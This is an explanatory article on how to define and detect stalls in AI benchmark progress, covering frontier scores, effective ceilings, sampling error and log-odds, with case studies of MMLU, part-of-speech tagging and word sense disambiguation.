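# Plateaus in benchmark progress: how to define and detect a stall before the ceiling

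## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tasks are usually written questions, mathematics problems or code to repair, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and forecasters and policymakers read them as evidence of how fast the technology is moving.

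The best score on a benchmark sometimes stops rising for months or years. This can happen because scores have reached the test's ceiling or because nobody has run newer models on it. Occasionally, it happens because models have stopped improving. Telling these cases apart takes some definitions and a little statistics.

Tidewater, a benchmark invented for this example, consists of 500 multiple-choice questions about shipping law, with four options each. A researcher shows the model a question and compares the letter it returns with an answer key. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes a real test that works the same way, and explains that it uses multiple choice because a program can mark the answers by matching text, while open-ended answers are harder to evaluate.

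A run's protocol consists of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the attempts and tools the model is allowed, and the scoring method. The same model can get different scores under different protocols. This matters most on tests where the model works through many steps with tools. For these tests, an online textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its scaffold (the software that runs the model and feeds results back to it) together as the thing being tested, because the scaffold contributes substantially to the result.

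### The frontier score moves in steps

The frontier score is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, under a stated protocol. Suppose the best model scores 34% when the Tidewater benchmark appears. Eight months later a new model scores 46%. The next model scores 44%, so the frontier score stays at 46%, and the one after that raises it to 61%.

The frontier score is the highest result published so far, so it never falls, and it rises only when somebody publishes a higher one. Its graph therefore rises in steps, even if developers are making smooth progress between releases. The length of each flat stretch depends partly on release schedules, so four flat months are weak evidence of a stall if developers release a major model twice a year.

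*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) plots the record as a line and every reported result as a dot. When the line is flat, many dots below it mean that people kept testing models and failed to beat the record, while no dots mean that nobody reported any results.

### Floor, effective ceiling and headroom

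The floor is the score expected from guessing. With four options it is 25%, so Tidewater's opening score of 34% is nine points better than chance. Ott and colleagues point out that the floor depends on the dataset as well as the metric. With two possible answers, for example, it is 50% when both are equally common but differs when one is more common.

The effective ceiling is the highest score a faultless model could expect, given errors in the questions and the answer key. Suppose that 25 of the 500 entries in Tidewater's key are wrong. A faultless model would answer those questions correctly, lose 25 marks, and score 95%. If those 25 questions were instead ambiguous, each with two defensible options, a faultless model would match the key on about half of them and could expect 97.5%. To calculate the ceiling, an auditor therefore has to record what is wrong with the faulty questions as well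 as how many there are. A model that scores clearly above the ceiling is reproducing mistakes in the key, which may mean that its training data contained the test.

Headroom is the distance between the frontier score and the effective ceiling. Tidewater's frontier score is 61% and its effective ceiling is 95%, so it has 34 points of headroom, not the 39 that would remain if the ceiling were 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses the general-knowledge test MMLU to describe a benchmark's life cycle, in which scores start near the guessing floor and eventually bunch under a ceiling set by errors.

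### Why a curve goes flat

Ott and colleagues name three explanations for a long halt in progress: technical capability has not improved, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. A faulty answer key, a gap between releases or a coarse measure can also produce a plateau.

| Cause | How it might look on Tidewater | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No room left | The best models score 94%, one point below the effective ceiling | The estimate of the ceiling |
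| Faulty answer key | Scores stop at 85%, and an audit finds 75 wrong entries in the key, not 25 | Questions that every strong model "fails" |
| No technique | Developers test many new models, and all of them score about 61% | Results below the record; other tests of the same skill |
| No one trying | Developers release better models but no longer run Tidewater | The date of the latest result |
| No new models released | Eight months pass without a major release | The release calendar |
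| A measure too coarse | New models gain two points, and chance alone moves scores by more | The sampling error |

A faulty answer key lowers the effective ceiling, so it is a hidden case of having no room left. It has its own row because the mistake it causes is easy to make. If errors in the key lower the ceiling to 85%, someone who believes the ceiling is 95% will think a model scoring 85% can still gain ten points.

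Of the possible causes of a plateau, only a missing technique means that models have stopped getting better at the task. It is also the hardest cause to confirm directly, and researchers usually infer it by ruling out the others. Even then, the halt may not last. Ott and colleagues grouped progress curves by shape and found that one recurring pattern is a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump.

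### Stall, plateau, saturation and stagnation

A stall is a stated period in which the frontier score gains less than a stated amount while headroom remains. For example, "Tidewater's frontier score gained less than three points in twelve months, with at least ten points of headroom" can be checked, while "Tidewater has stalled" is too vague. A plateau is a stall that lasts two years or more.

Saturation and stagnation describe the top of a leaderboard at a single date. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation. They acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, because reliable estimates of noise and of ceilings are rare.

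If the five best models on Tidewater score between 92% and 94%, the benchmark is saturated, and a developer who wants to compare them needs a harder test. If they score between 60% and 62%, it is stagnating, and something other than the ceiling is limiting their scores.

A benchmark's frontier score can also stop rising because developers abandon the test. Suppose the record reaches 80% in the third year, and every developer then switches to a newer test. The frontier score stays at 80%. This meets the definition of a plateau, since 15 points of headroom remain, but it provides no information about later models. Ott and colleagues class a benchmark as disbanded from the year after which no further results appear.

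A stall and stagnation can occur separately. If one model holds the record at 70% for two years while its rivals score 55%, progress has stalled with a clear leader. If five developers release near-identical models in the same month, all scoring about 61%, and one of them reaches 75% the next month, there has been stagnation for a few weeks but no stall.

### Sampling error

Tidewater's authors could have written 500 different questions about the same law, and any given model would have found some of those sets easier than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool. For answers marked right or wrong it is

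SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If two models' scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two scores near 80%, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, that is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The scores need to be roughly five points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

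When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than treating their scores as independent. Strong models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the chance variation cancels. Suppose that model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 415, a gap of three percentage points. A alone is right on 20 questions and B alone on 35. The standard error of the difference, calculated from those 55 disagreements, is 1.5 points, so the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error is 2.5 points and the same gap is not significant.

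*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. But pairing requires question-level results for both models, which a published table of totals does not contain.

Even with pairing, Tidewater's 500 questions would show a true three-point gain as significant only about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gain of a given size. Based on the disagreements between A and B, detecting a true three-point gain 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms would take about 950 questions. Miller's own example, on different assumptions, gives 969, but it uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated correlation gives 1/12. Using 1/12 would lower the answer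 to about 727.

The simple formula can also understate uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The formula fails at the extremes, where a model that gets 20 out of 20 receives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, puts that model's true accuracy between about 84% and 100%.

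Related questions can also make a test less informative than its length suggests. If Tidewater drew its 500 questions from 50 court cases, ten from each, a model that misread one case might lose several marks together. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates.

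How much of this error matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. "Will any model score 90% on Tidewater?" is about benchmark accuracy. Every model answers the same questions, so the only noise left is variation in a model's answers from run to run. "Have models stopped improving at shipping law?" is about generalized accuracy, so the full sampling error applies.

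Averaging several runs reduces run-to-run noise, sometimes by a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between two typical models at 11 points with the unpaired method, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

A frontier score is the highest of many noisy results, so it tends to overstate the model's true level. If ten equally able models had independent errors of 1.8 points, the highest score would be on average 2.8 points too high. Real models answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is probably smaller. Still, one lucky record can make the following months look like a stall.

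### Rescaled scores and log-odds

Points are an awkward unit for progress, because a raw score mixes ability with guessing and with errors in the key. A rescaled score removes both:

p = (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On Tidewater, with a floor of 25% and an effective ceiling of 95%, a score of 60% becomes p = 0.5. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar rescaling for the company's public ranking of open models, with the random baseline at zero and the maximum possible score at the top. Using the effective ceiling rather than the maximum possible score allows for the faulty questions.

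The next step is to take the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The reason comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. As *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) sets out, ability and difficulty both lie on a log-odds scale. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. If all of Tidewater's questions were equally hard, a constant yearly gain in ability would add a constant amount to the log-odds. Here is what a gain of 0.8 a year would do to the score:

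| Year | Log-odds | p | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 0.17 | 37% | |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 47% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 60% | 13 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 73% | 13 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 83% | 10 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 89% | 6 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 92% | 3 |

Yearly gains fall from 13 points to 3, although ability rises by the same amount every year. Near the top, a model already answers almost every question correctly, so few questions remain on which extra ability can raise the score.

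Real questions differ in difficulty, and the log-odds cannot fully correct for that. Suppose half of Tidewater's questions were easy and the other half extremely difficult. Models would climb to about 60% by answering all the sound easy questions correctly and guessing on the rest, and would stay there until they were able enough to start solving the difficult ones. Their scores would stall 35 points below the ceiling even though their ability was improving as fast as before.

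The log-odds also magnify errors near the ceiling. At a score of 60%, the 95% interval for Tidewater runs from about −0.25 to 0.25 in log-odds. At 91.5%, it runs from 2.4 to 4.2, more than three times as wide. Raising the ceiling from 95% to 97.5% lowers the log-odds at 91.5% from 2.9 to 2.4. The log-odds are undefined for a score at or above the ceiling.

METR, a research group that rates models by how long human programmers take to do the tasks the models can complete, ran into a version of this problem in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

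## MMLU from 2020 to 2026

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it after language models had reached human-level scores on two earlier tests within about a year of each test's release. MMLU became one of the scores that developers quoted most often. But between March 2023 and May 2024, the best models gained only about two points on it. This could mean either that the models had stopped improving or that the test no longer measured their improvement.

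MMLU covers 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 14,079 questions in the test set, while the public copy that later auditors used has 14,042.

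In the standard "5-shot" protocol, the prompt contains five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the test question and the word "Answer:". A program then reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model cannot write out reasoning first.

Hendrycks and colleagues also published two figures for human performance. Crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. The expert figure, 89.8%, is an estimate based on the 95th-percentile scores of human candidates on the real exams the questions came from (about 87% for the medical licensing exam), with educated guesses where no such score was available. The expert estimate is not a ceiling, since a faultless model could score higher.

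### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1

The scores below come mostly from the papers that introduced the test or the models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 and UnifiedQA. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives Gopher's score, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives Chinchilla's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores for GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, and *Gemini* (2023) reports two scores for Gemini Ultra. The last two rows come from Lee, who does not state the protocols.

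| Date | Model | Developer | Score | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 43.9% | 5-shot |
| Sep 2020 | UnifiedQA | Allen Institute for AI | 48.9% | Extra training on other question sets |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 60.0% | 5-shot |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 67.6% | 5-shot |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Google | 75.2% | 5-shot |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4% | 5-shot |
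| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | 83.7% | 5-shot |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | 90.0% | 32 reasoned answers and a vote |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 88.7% | Not stated |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 90.2% | Not stated |

Even the starting point, the frontier score in 2020, depends on the protocol. It was 48.9% if models could be trained further on other question-answering data and 43.9% if they could not. The higher score came from UnifiedQA, which had this extra training and beat GPT-3 although it had 11 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

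The table also shows an earlier flat stretch, with no new record between September 2020 and December 2021. *Scaling Language Models* still used the two 2020 scores for comparison. The gap lasted 15 months, slightly longer than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It ended with a gain of 11 points, so the length of a flat stretch is weak evidence of what will follow.

The average hides large differences between subjects. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, barely better than guessing. By March 2022, Chinchilla had passed 90% on US foreign policy, international law, sociology, and high school government and politics. But it did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Scores on the easier subjects were nearing the maximum while scores on the harder ones had hardly improved, so later gains had to come from a shrinking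 part of the test.

### The flat stretch after GPT-4

GPT-4 beat the previous record by 11 points. In the 15 months up to its release, the record rose 26 points, from Gopher's 60.0% to GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scored only 2.3 points higher. By mid-2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 also scored about 88%.

GPT-4o scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU. With 14,042 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points and the difference has a standard error of about 0.4, so the gain is statistically significant if both models took the test in the same way. But a change of protocol can move a score by much more than 2.3 points.

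In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU and presented it as the first model to exceed the expert estimate of 89.8%. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer 32 times. If enough of those answers agreed, Google used the most common one. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without writing out any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

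*Gemini* gives scores for both models under both protocols:

| Model | 5-shot | 32 reasoned answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |

Gemini Ultra is 2.7 points behind GPT-4 in one column and about the same distance ahead in the other. Switching protocols added 0.9 points to GPT-4's score and 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside test of the smaller Gemini Pro and several rival models, found that asking for written reasoning lowered some MMLU scores, probably because most questions test knowledge and need little reasoning.

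The choice of protocol changes the length of the flat stretch. If only 5-shot scores count, Gemini Ultra sets no record, and the frontier score stays at 86.4% through the end of 2023. It is then unclear whether GPT-4o ended the stretch, because its score may come from a different protocol. If all protocols count, the stretch after GPT-4 lasts only nine months and ends with Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, a gain of 3.6 points. A new stretch then begins, because GPT-4o scored lower. The next score in the table to beat Gemini Ultra's is GPT-4.1's in 2025, by 0.2 points.

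### The effective ceiling

The room for improvement left above GPT-4's score depends on how many of MMLU's questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and named the checked set MMLU-Redux.

The 14 annotators, who all helped write the paper, checked in order whether each question was clear, whether its options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the answer key agreed. They also searched for each question's original source and compared its answer with MMLU's. Some of the faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, for example, the last part of a question that ran over several lines could become option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key.

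About 5.9% of the questions in the sample were faulty. Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its size and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The weighted figure is higher mainly because of professional law, by far the largest subject, where 18 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Law accounts for nearly a third of the estimated faults. The standard error from sampling is about half a percentage point, most of which comes from the 100 law questions.

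Annotators also disagree somewhat about what counts as a fault. Three annotators independently checked five of the subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

Subtracting 6.5 from 100 gives a ceiling of 93.5%. Lee puts the limit at about this level and writes that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. That would be true if a faultless model lost the mark on every faulty question, but it would be certain to lose the mark only where the key names a wrong option. The breakdown of faults in MMLU-Redux allows a better estimate:

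| Fault | Share of MMLU | Marks a faultless model can expect | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key names a wrong option | 1.42% | None | 1.42 |
| No option is correct | 0.62% | One in four, by guessing | 0.47 |
| Several options are correct | 1.54% | One in two, if two options are correct | 0.77 |
| The question or its options are unclear | 2.91% | All, if the model can work out what the question means; one in four, if it has to guess | 0 to 2.18 |
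| All faults | 6.49% | | 2.66 to 4.84 |

On these assumptions, the effective ceiling is between about 95.2% and 97.3%. It could be slightly higher, because most of the questions with several correct answers are in professional law, where Gema and colleagues note that the test assumes US law without saying so. A model that answers according to US law can often choose the intended answer.

Actual scores suggest that models do earn marks on faulty questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology overall and 91% on the sound questions in the sample. If 43% of all the virology questions are sound, as in the sample, the model must have matched the answer key on roughly 37% of the faulty ones. The key is wrong for more than half of the faulty questions, so the model probably matched it on most of the others. This would put the ceiling towards the top of the range. But memorising some of the answers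 from training data could produce the same result.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which led Gema and colleagues to suspect memorisation. The type of fault could also explain this result. In both subjects, most of the faulty questions have several correct answers (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), so a model can often match the key without having seen it.

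Models can also lose marks by giving no answer, regardless of what they know. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, an outside test of Gemini Pro, found that the model responded to only 28% of the questions on human sexuality and 85% of those on moral scenarios. Marking the missing answers in these two subjects as wrong lowers the model's score on the full test by about 1.6 points, which is most of the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores.

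### Log-odds under two ceilings

Part of the slowdown after GPT-4 could come from measuring progress in percentage points. Log-odds correct for this but require a value for the ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%, GPT-4's rescaled score is (86.4 − 25) / (93.5 − 25) = 0.896, and the log-odds are ln(0.896 / 0.104) = 2.16. The table repeats the calculation for the other models, and then for a ceiling of 97%, which is close to the upper estimate from MMLU-Redux.

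| Model | Score | Log-odds, ceiling 93.5% | Log-odds, ceiling 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | −0.96 | −1.03 |
| Gopher | 60.0% | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Chinchilla | 67.6% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 2.16 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 2.59 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 2.98 | 2.26 |
| Any model scoring 93% | 93.0% | 4.91 | 2.83 |

The frontier score rose 17 points a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and two points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, about 12% of the earlier pace. In log-odds, the later pace was about 30% of the earlier pace with the lower ceiling and about 22% with the higher ceiling. The raw-point scale therefore accounts for some of the slowdown, but a large slowdown remains under either ceiling.

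At higher scores, the choice of ceiling matters much more. Lee reports that frontier models released since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. With a ceiling of 93.5%, moving from GPT-4o's 88.7% to 93% is a gain of 2.33 in log-odds, or three quarters of the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With a ceiling of 97%, the same move is a gain of 0.80, or less than a third of that distance. Someone could therefore argue that progress continued at a good pace after 2024 by choosing the lower ceiling, or argue the opposite by choosing the higher one.

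Converting scores to log-odds does not correct for a change of protocol. With the lower ceiling, switching Gemini Ultra from 5-shot to voting raises its log-odds by 1.14, more than two and a half times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The ratio is about the same with the higher ceiling. GPT-4o's protocol may differ from GPT-4's, so the true gain between them could be noticeably larger or smaller than either column shows.

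These choices can also decide whether the period counts as a stall. Suppose a stall is defined as a gain of less than three points in twelve months, with at least ten points of headroom at the start. Under a ceiling of 97%, GPT-4 had 10.6 points of headroom, so the year after its release was a stall unless Gemini Ultra's voting score of 90.04% counts, which would make the gain more than three points. Under a ceiling of 93.5%, GPT-4 had only 7.1 points of headroom, so the same year was not a stall whether or not that score counts.

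### Harder tests in the same months

In 2023, scores also mostly stopped rising on tests with more room for improvement, which suggests that MMLU's ceiling did not cause its flat stretch. *Gemini* reports scores of 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. On 150 newer competition problems, the scores were 32% and 30%, each with a standard error of nearly four points. The two models were also within a point of each other on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on a programming test that Google wrote and kept off the web.

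Gemini Ultra led by seven points on HumanEval, but that test has only 164 problems, so the gap could be due to chance. Taken together, the results suggest that Gemini Ultra was roughly level with GPT-4 nine months after GPT-4's release. MMLU's ceiling cannot explain this, because the two models were also roughly level on tests with plenty of headroom. The simplest explanation for the first part of the flat stretch is that no developer had yet published results for a clearly better model.

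Google measured GPT-4 at 52.9% on MATH in November 2023, while an earlier published figure was 50.3%. OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime, or the two testers may have used different prompts. In either case, the comparison could miss some progress because it treats GPT-4 as a single fixed model.

The evidence for 2024, however, suggests that MMLU understated the improvement between models. It comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question and more problems that require several steps of reasoning. The paper that introduced it, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), reports results for more than 50 models. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, by one point on MMLU but nine on MMLU-Pro.

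Some of this difference is expected, because a test with more headroom spreads strong models further apart. Measuring the gaps in log-odds corrects for this. If GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.7% on MMLU, one point below GPT-4o, the gap was 0.13 to 0.21 in log-odds, depending on the ceiling. On MMLU-Pro, which has a floor of 10% and a ceiling of at most 100%, a nine-point gap is at least 0.40, and it is that small only if the two scores lie in the middle of the range. GPT-4o's lead was therefore at least about two to three times as large on MMLU-Pro, even after this correction.

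This is probably because the two tests measure different skills. *MMLU-Pro* found that models need to write out their reasoning to do well on the harder test, whereas MMLU depends mostly on knowledge. GPT-4o seems to have improved more at reasoning than at recall, and little of that improvement showed up in its MMLU score. This comparison covers only two OpenAI models from the spring of 2024, so it cannot show how much models improved over the full 14 months. It does show that a flat MMLU score in 2024 was poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

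### Saturation and replacement

Lee calls MMLU saturated and suggests that differences between scores from 88% to 93% could be random noise. Sampling error alone does not account for differences across that whole range, because a gap of about 0.7 points between two such scores is already statistically significant by the simple formula on a test with 14,042 questions.

Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They calculate the standard error as if a test contained only the square root of its number of questions, because very large tests would otherwise almost never count as saturated. For MMLU this means about 118 questions, and two models must differ by more than seven points to count as distinguishable. They chose the square root rather than deriving it from sampling theory. They also sort 60 benchmarks into five bands of saturation. When they used the full number of questions instead,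 only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

Differences in protocol are a better reason to distrust small gaps. Gemini Ultra's two scores are 6.3 points apart, which is wider than the whole range. Unless two developers ran MMLU the same way, a gap of two or three points between their models is weak evidence of which is better.

According to Lee, AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores in the year before April 2026, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. Developers have many other tests to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A record still at about 90% therefore provides no information about the models of 2026.

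MMLU-Pro has taken over part of MMLU's role. Its test set has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. It leaves out many of MMLU's easy factual questions, and its additional answer options cut the score from guessing from 25% to 10%. It was still in use in 2026. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) ran the full test set, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) made a harder version by adding more wrong options. But MMLU-Pro reuses part of the original test, and Gema and colleagues found that some of the original errors survive in it, so its effective ceiling is also below 100%.

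Other tests used new, harder questions. GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% on it. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-authored an even harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, with questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Lee reports that the best score rose from 13.4% when the test appeared to 44.7% by April 2026, while MMLU scores barely changed.

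## Four tasks on which scores stood still for years

MMLU's flat stretch lasted little more than a year, and a change of protocol could make it look shorter. Scores on some other tests have stood still for much longer, and researchers have since explained four of these plateaus. Problems with the answer keys caused much of the stall in part-of-speech tagging and word sense disambiguation. On the Winograd Schema Challenge and ARC-AGI-1, scores stayed low because the programs of the time could not do the tasks.

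### Part-of-speech tagging

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The standard English test uses Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection that has hardly changed since the mid-1990s. Developers train a tagger on about 912,000 words and punctuation marks, then test it on another 129,654.

*Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning, 2011) reports that the tagger maintained by Manning's group at Stanford labelled 97.21% of the test words correctly in 2003 and 97.32% in 2010, or about 140 more words. The 2010 score was close to the best published result at the time. Lecture slides from UT Austin list a tagger from 2000 at 96.9% and the best tagger of 2019 at 97.5%, a gain of 0.6 points in nearly two decades.

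Many researchers thought that taggers could not get any better. According to Manning, they believed that human annotators agree on only 97% of words, which would put the taggers slightly above human level. He thinks the figure came from a file in early releases of the Penn Treebank, which estimated that about 3% of the labels were wrong. If he is right, researchers mistook an estimate of the errors in one set of labels for a limit on human ability.

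The Treebank's creators measured agreement directly and got a lower figure. Two annotators working from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of words. When they instead corrected a program's output, which is how the final labels were produced, they disagreed on 4.1%. Some of that extra agreement probably came from both annotators leaving the program's labels unchanged. In separate work with much more detailed rules, annotators agreed on up to 99.3% of words. Agreement depends heavily on the instructions, so none of these figures can be the limit of the task.

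To find out what was holding the scores back, Manning took 100 of his tagger's errors and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The key is inconsistent, and the guidelines give no rule | 28% |
| The right label depends on the meaning of the wider text | 19.5% |
| A tagger could plausibly get it right | 16% |
| The key is wrong | 15.5% |
| There is no clear right answer | 12% |
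| The word is new to the tagger, or new in that role | 9% |

More than half of the errors (55.5%) come from faults in the answer key or from words that fit no category well. For example, the Treebank's two manuals disagree about whether "worth" is a preposition or an adjective in phrases like "worth ten dollars", and the annotators used both labels. Adwait Ratnaparkhi had earlier found that, for some common words, the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the label.

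These shares allow a rough estimate of the effective ceiling. The tagger got about 2.7% of words wrong. If a faultless tagger would still be marked wrong on 55.5% of those words, it would score about 98.5%. Manning sorted a small sample of errors by himself, so the estimate could be off by a few tenths of a point. It may also be slightly too high, because a real tagger can gain points by copying the annotators' mistakes, and a faultless tagger would lose those points.

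On this estimate, the taggers of 2010 had just over one point of headroom. Nearly half of that was in sentences such as "They set up absurd situations", where only the text around the sentence shows whether "set" is in the present or past tense. The taggers used only a few neighbouring words, which weren't enough to determine the tense.

Manning then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct common mistakes in the Treebank, and retrained the same tagger. On the set of articles he used for development, the scores were:

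| | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original training labels | 97.28% | 97.38% |
| Corrected training labels | 97.21% | 97.75% |

Correcting only the training labels lowered the score slightly, probably because the original tagger had learned the annotators' habits and was scored as correct for repeating them. Correcting both sets of labels helped most, raising the score on the final test articles from 97.32% to 97.67%. This was about three times the gain of the previous seven years, with no improvement in the tagger itself.

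Researchers had known about the errors for years but had not corrected them, partly to keep results comparable. Because of these errors, no tagger could have scored far above 98% on the original labels.

But a score near the ceiling did not mean that taggers had mastered English. *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* introduced a test of sentences that at least one of four standard taggers got wrong. Choosing sentences this way guarantees low scores, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well the taggers work. The paper's stronger evidence is that many of the failures were on quite straightforward sentences.

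### Word sense disambiguation and human agreement

Word sense disambiguation is the task of identifying which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or a financial institution. The standard English test takes its list of possible meanings from WordNet, a dictionary database that draws very fine distinctions between them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems' scores rose from 65–70% to the low 80s over about a decade, then stayed between 79% and 83% for years.

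Researchers came to regard 80% as a limit because human annotators agreed with each other about 80% of the time. In 2020, Bevilacqua and Navigli became the first to pass that level, with a system that also used information about how word meanings are related.

It was never a safe estimate of one. An agreement rate measures how often two people give the same answer, not how often a faultless system would match the key. The same agreement rate can go with very different ceilings, depending on why people disagree. Here are two simplified cases in which annotators agree 80% of the time:

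| | Annotators make slips | Some words are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every word has one right answer, and each annotator finds it 89.4% of the time | 60% of words are clear, and 40% fit two senses equally well |
| How often two annotators agree | 80% | 80% |
| Ceiling if one annotator writes the key | 89% | 80% |
| Ceiling if three annotators vote on the key | 97% | 80% |

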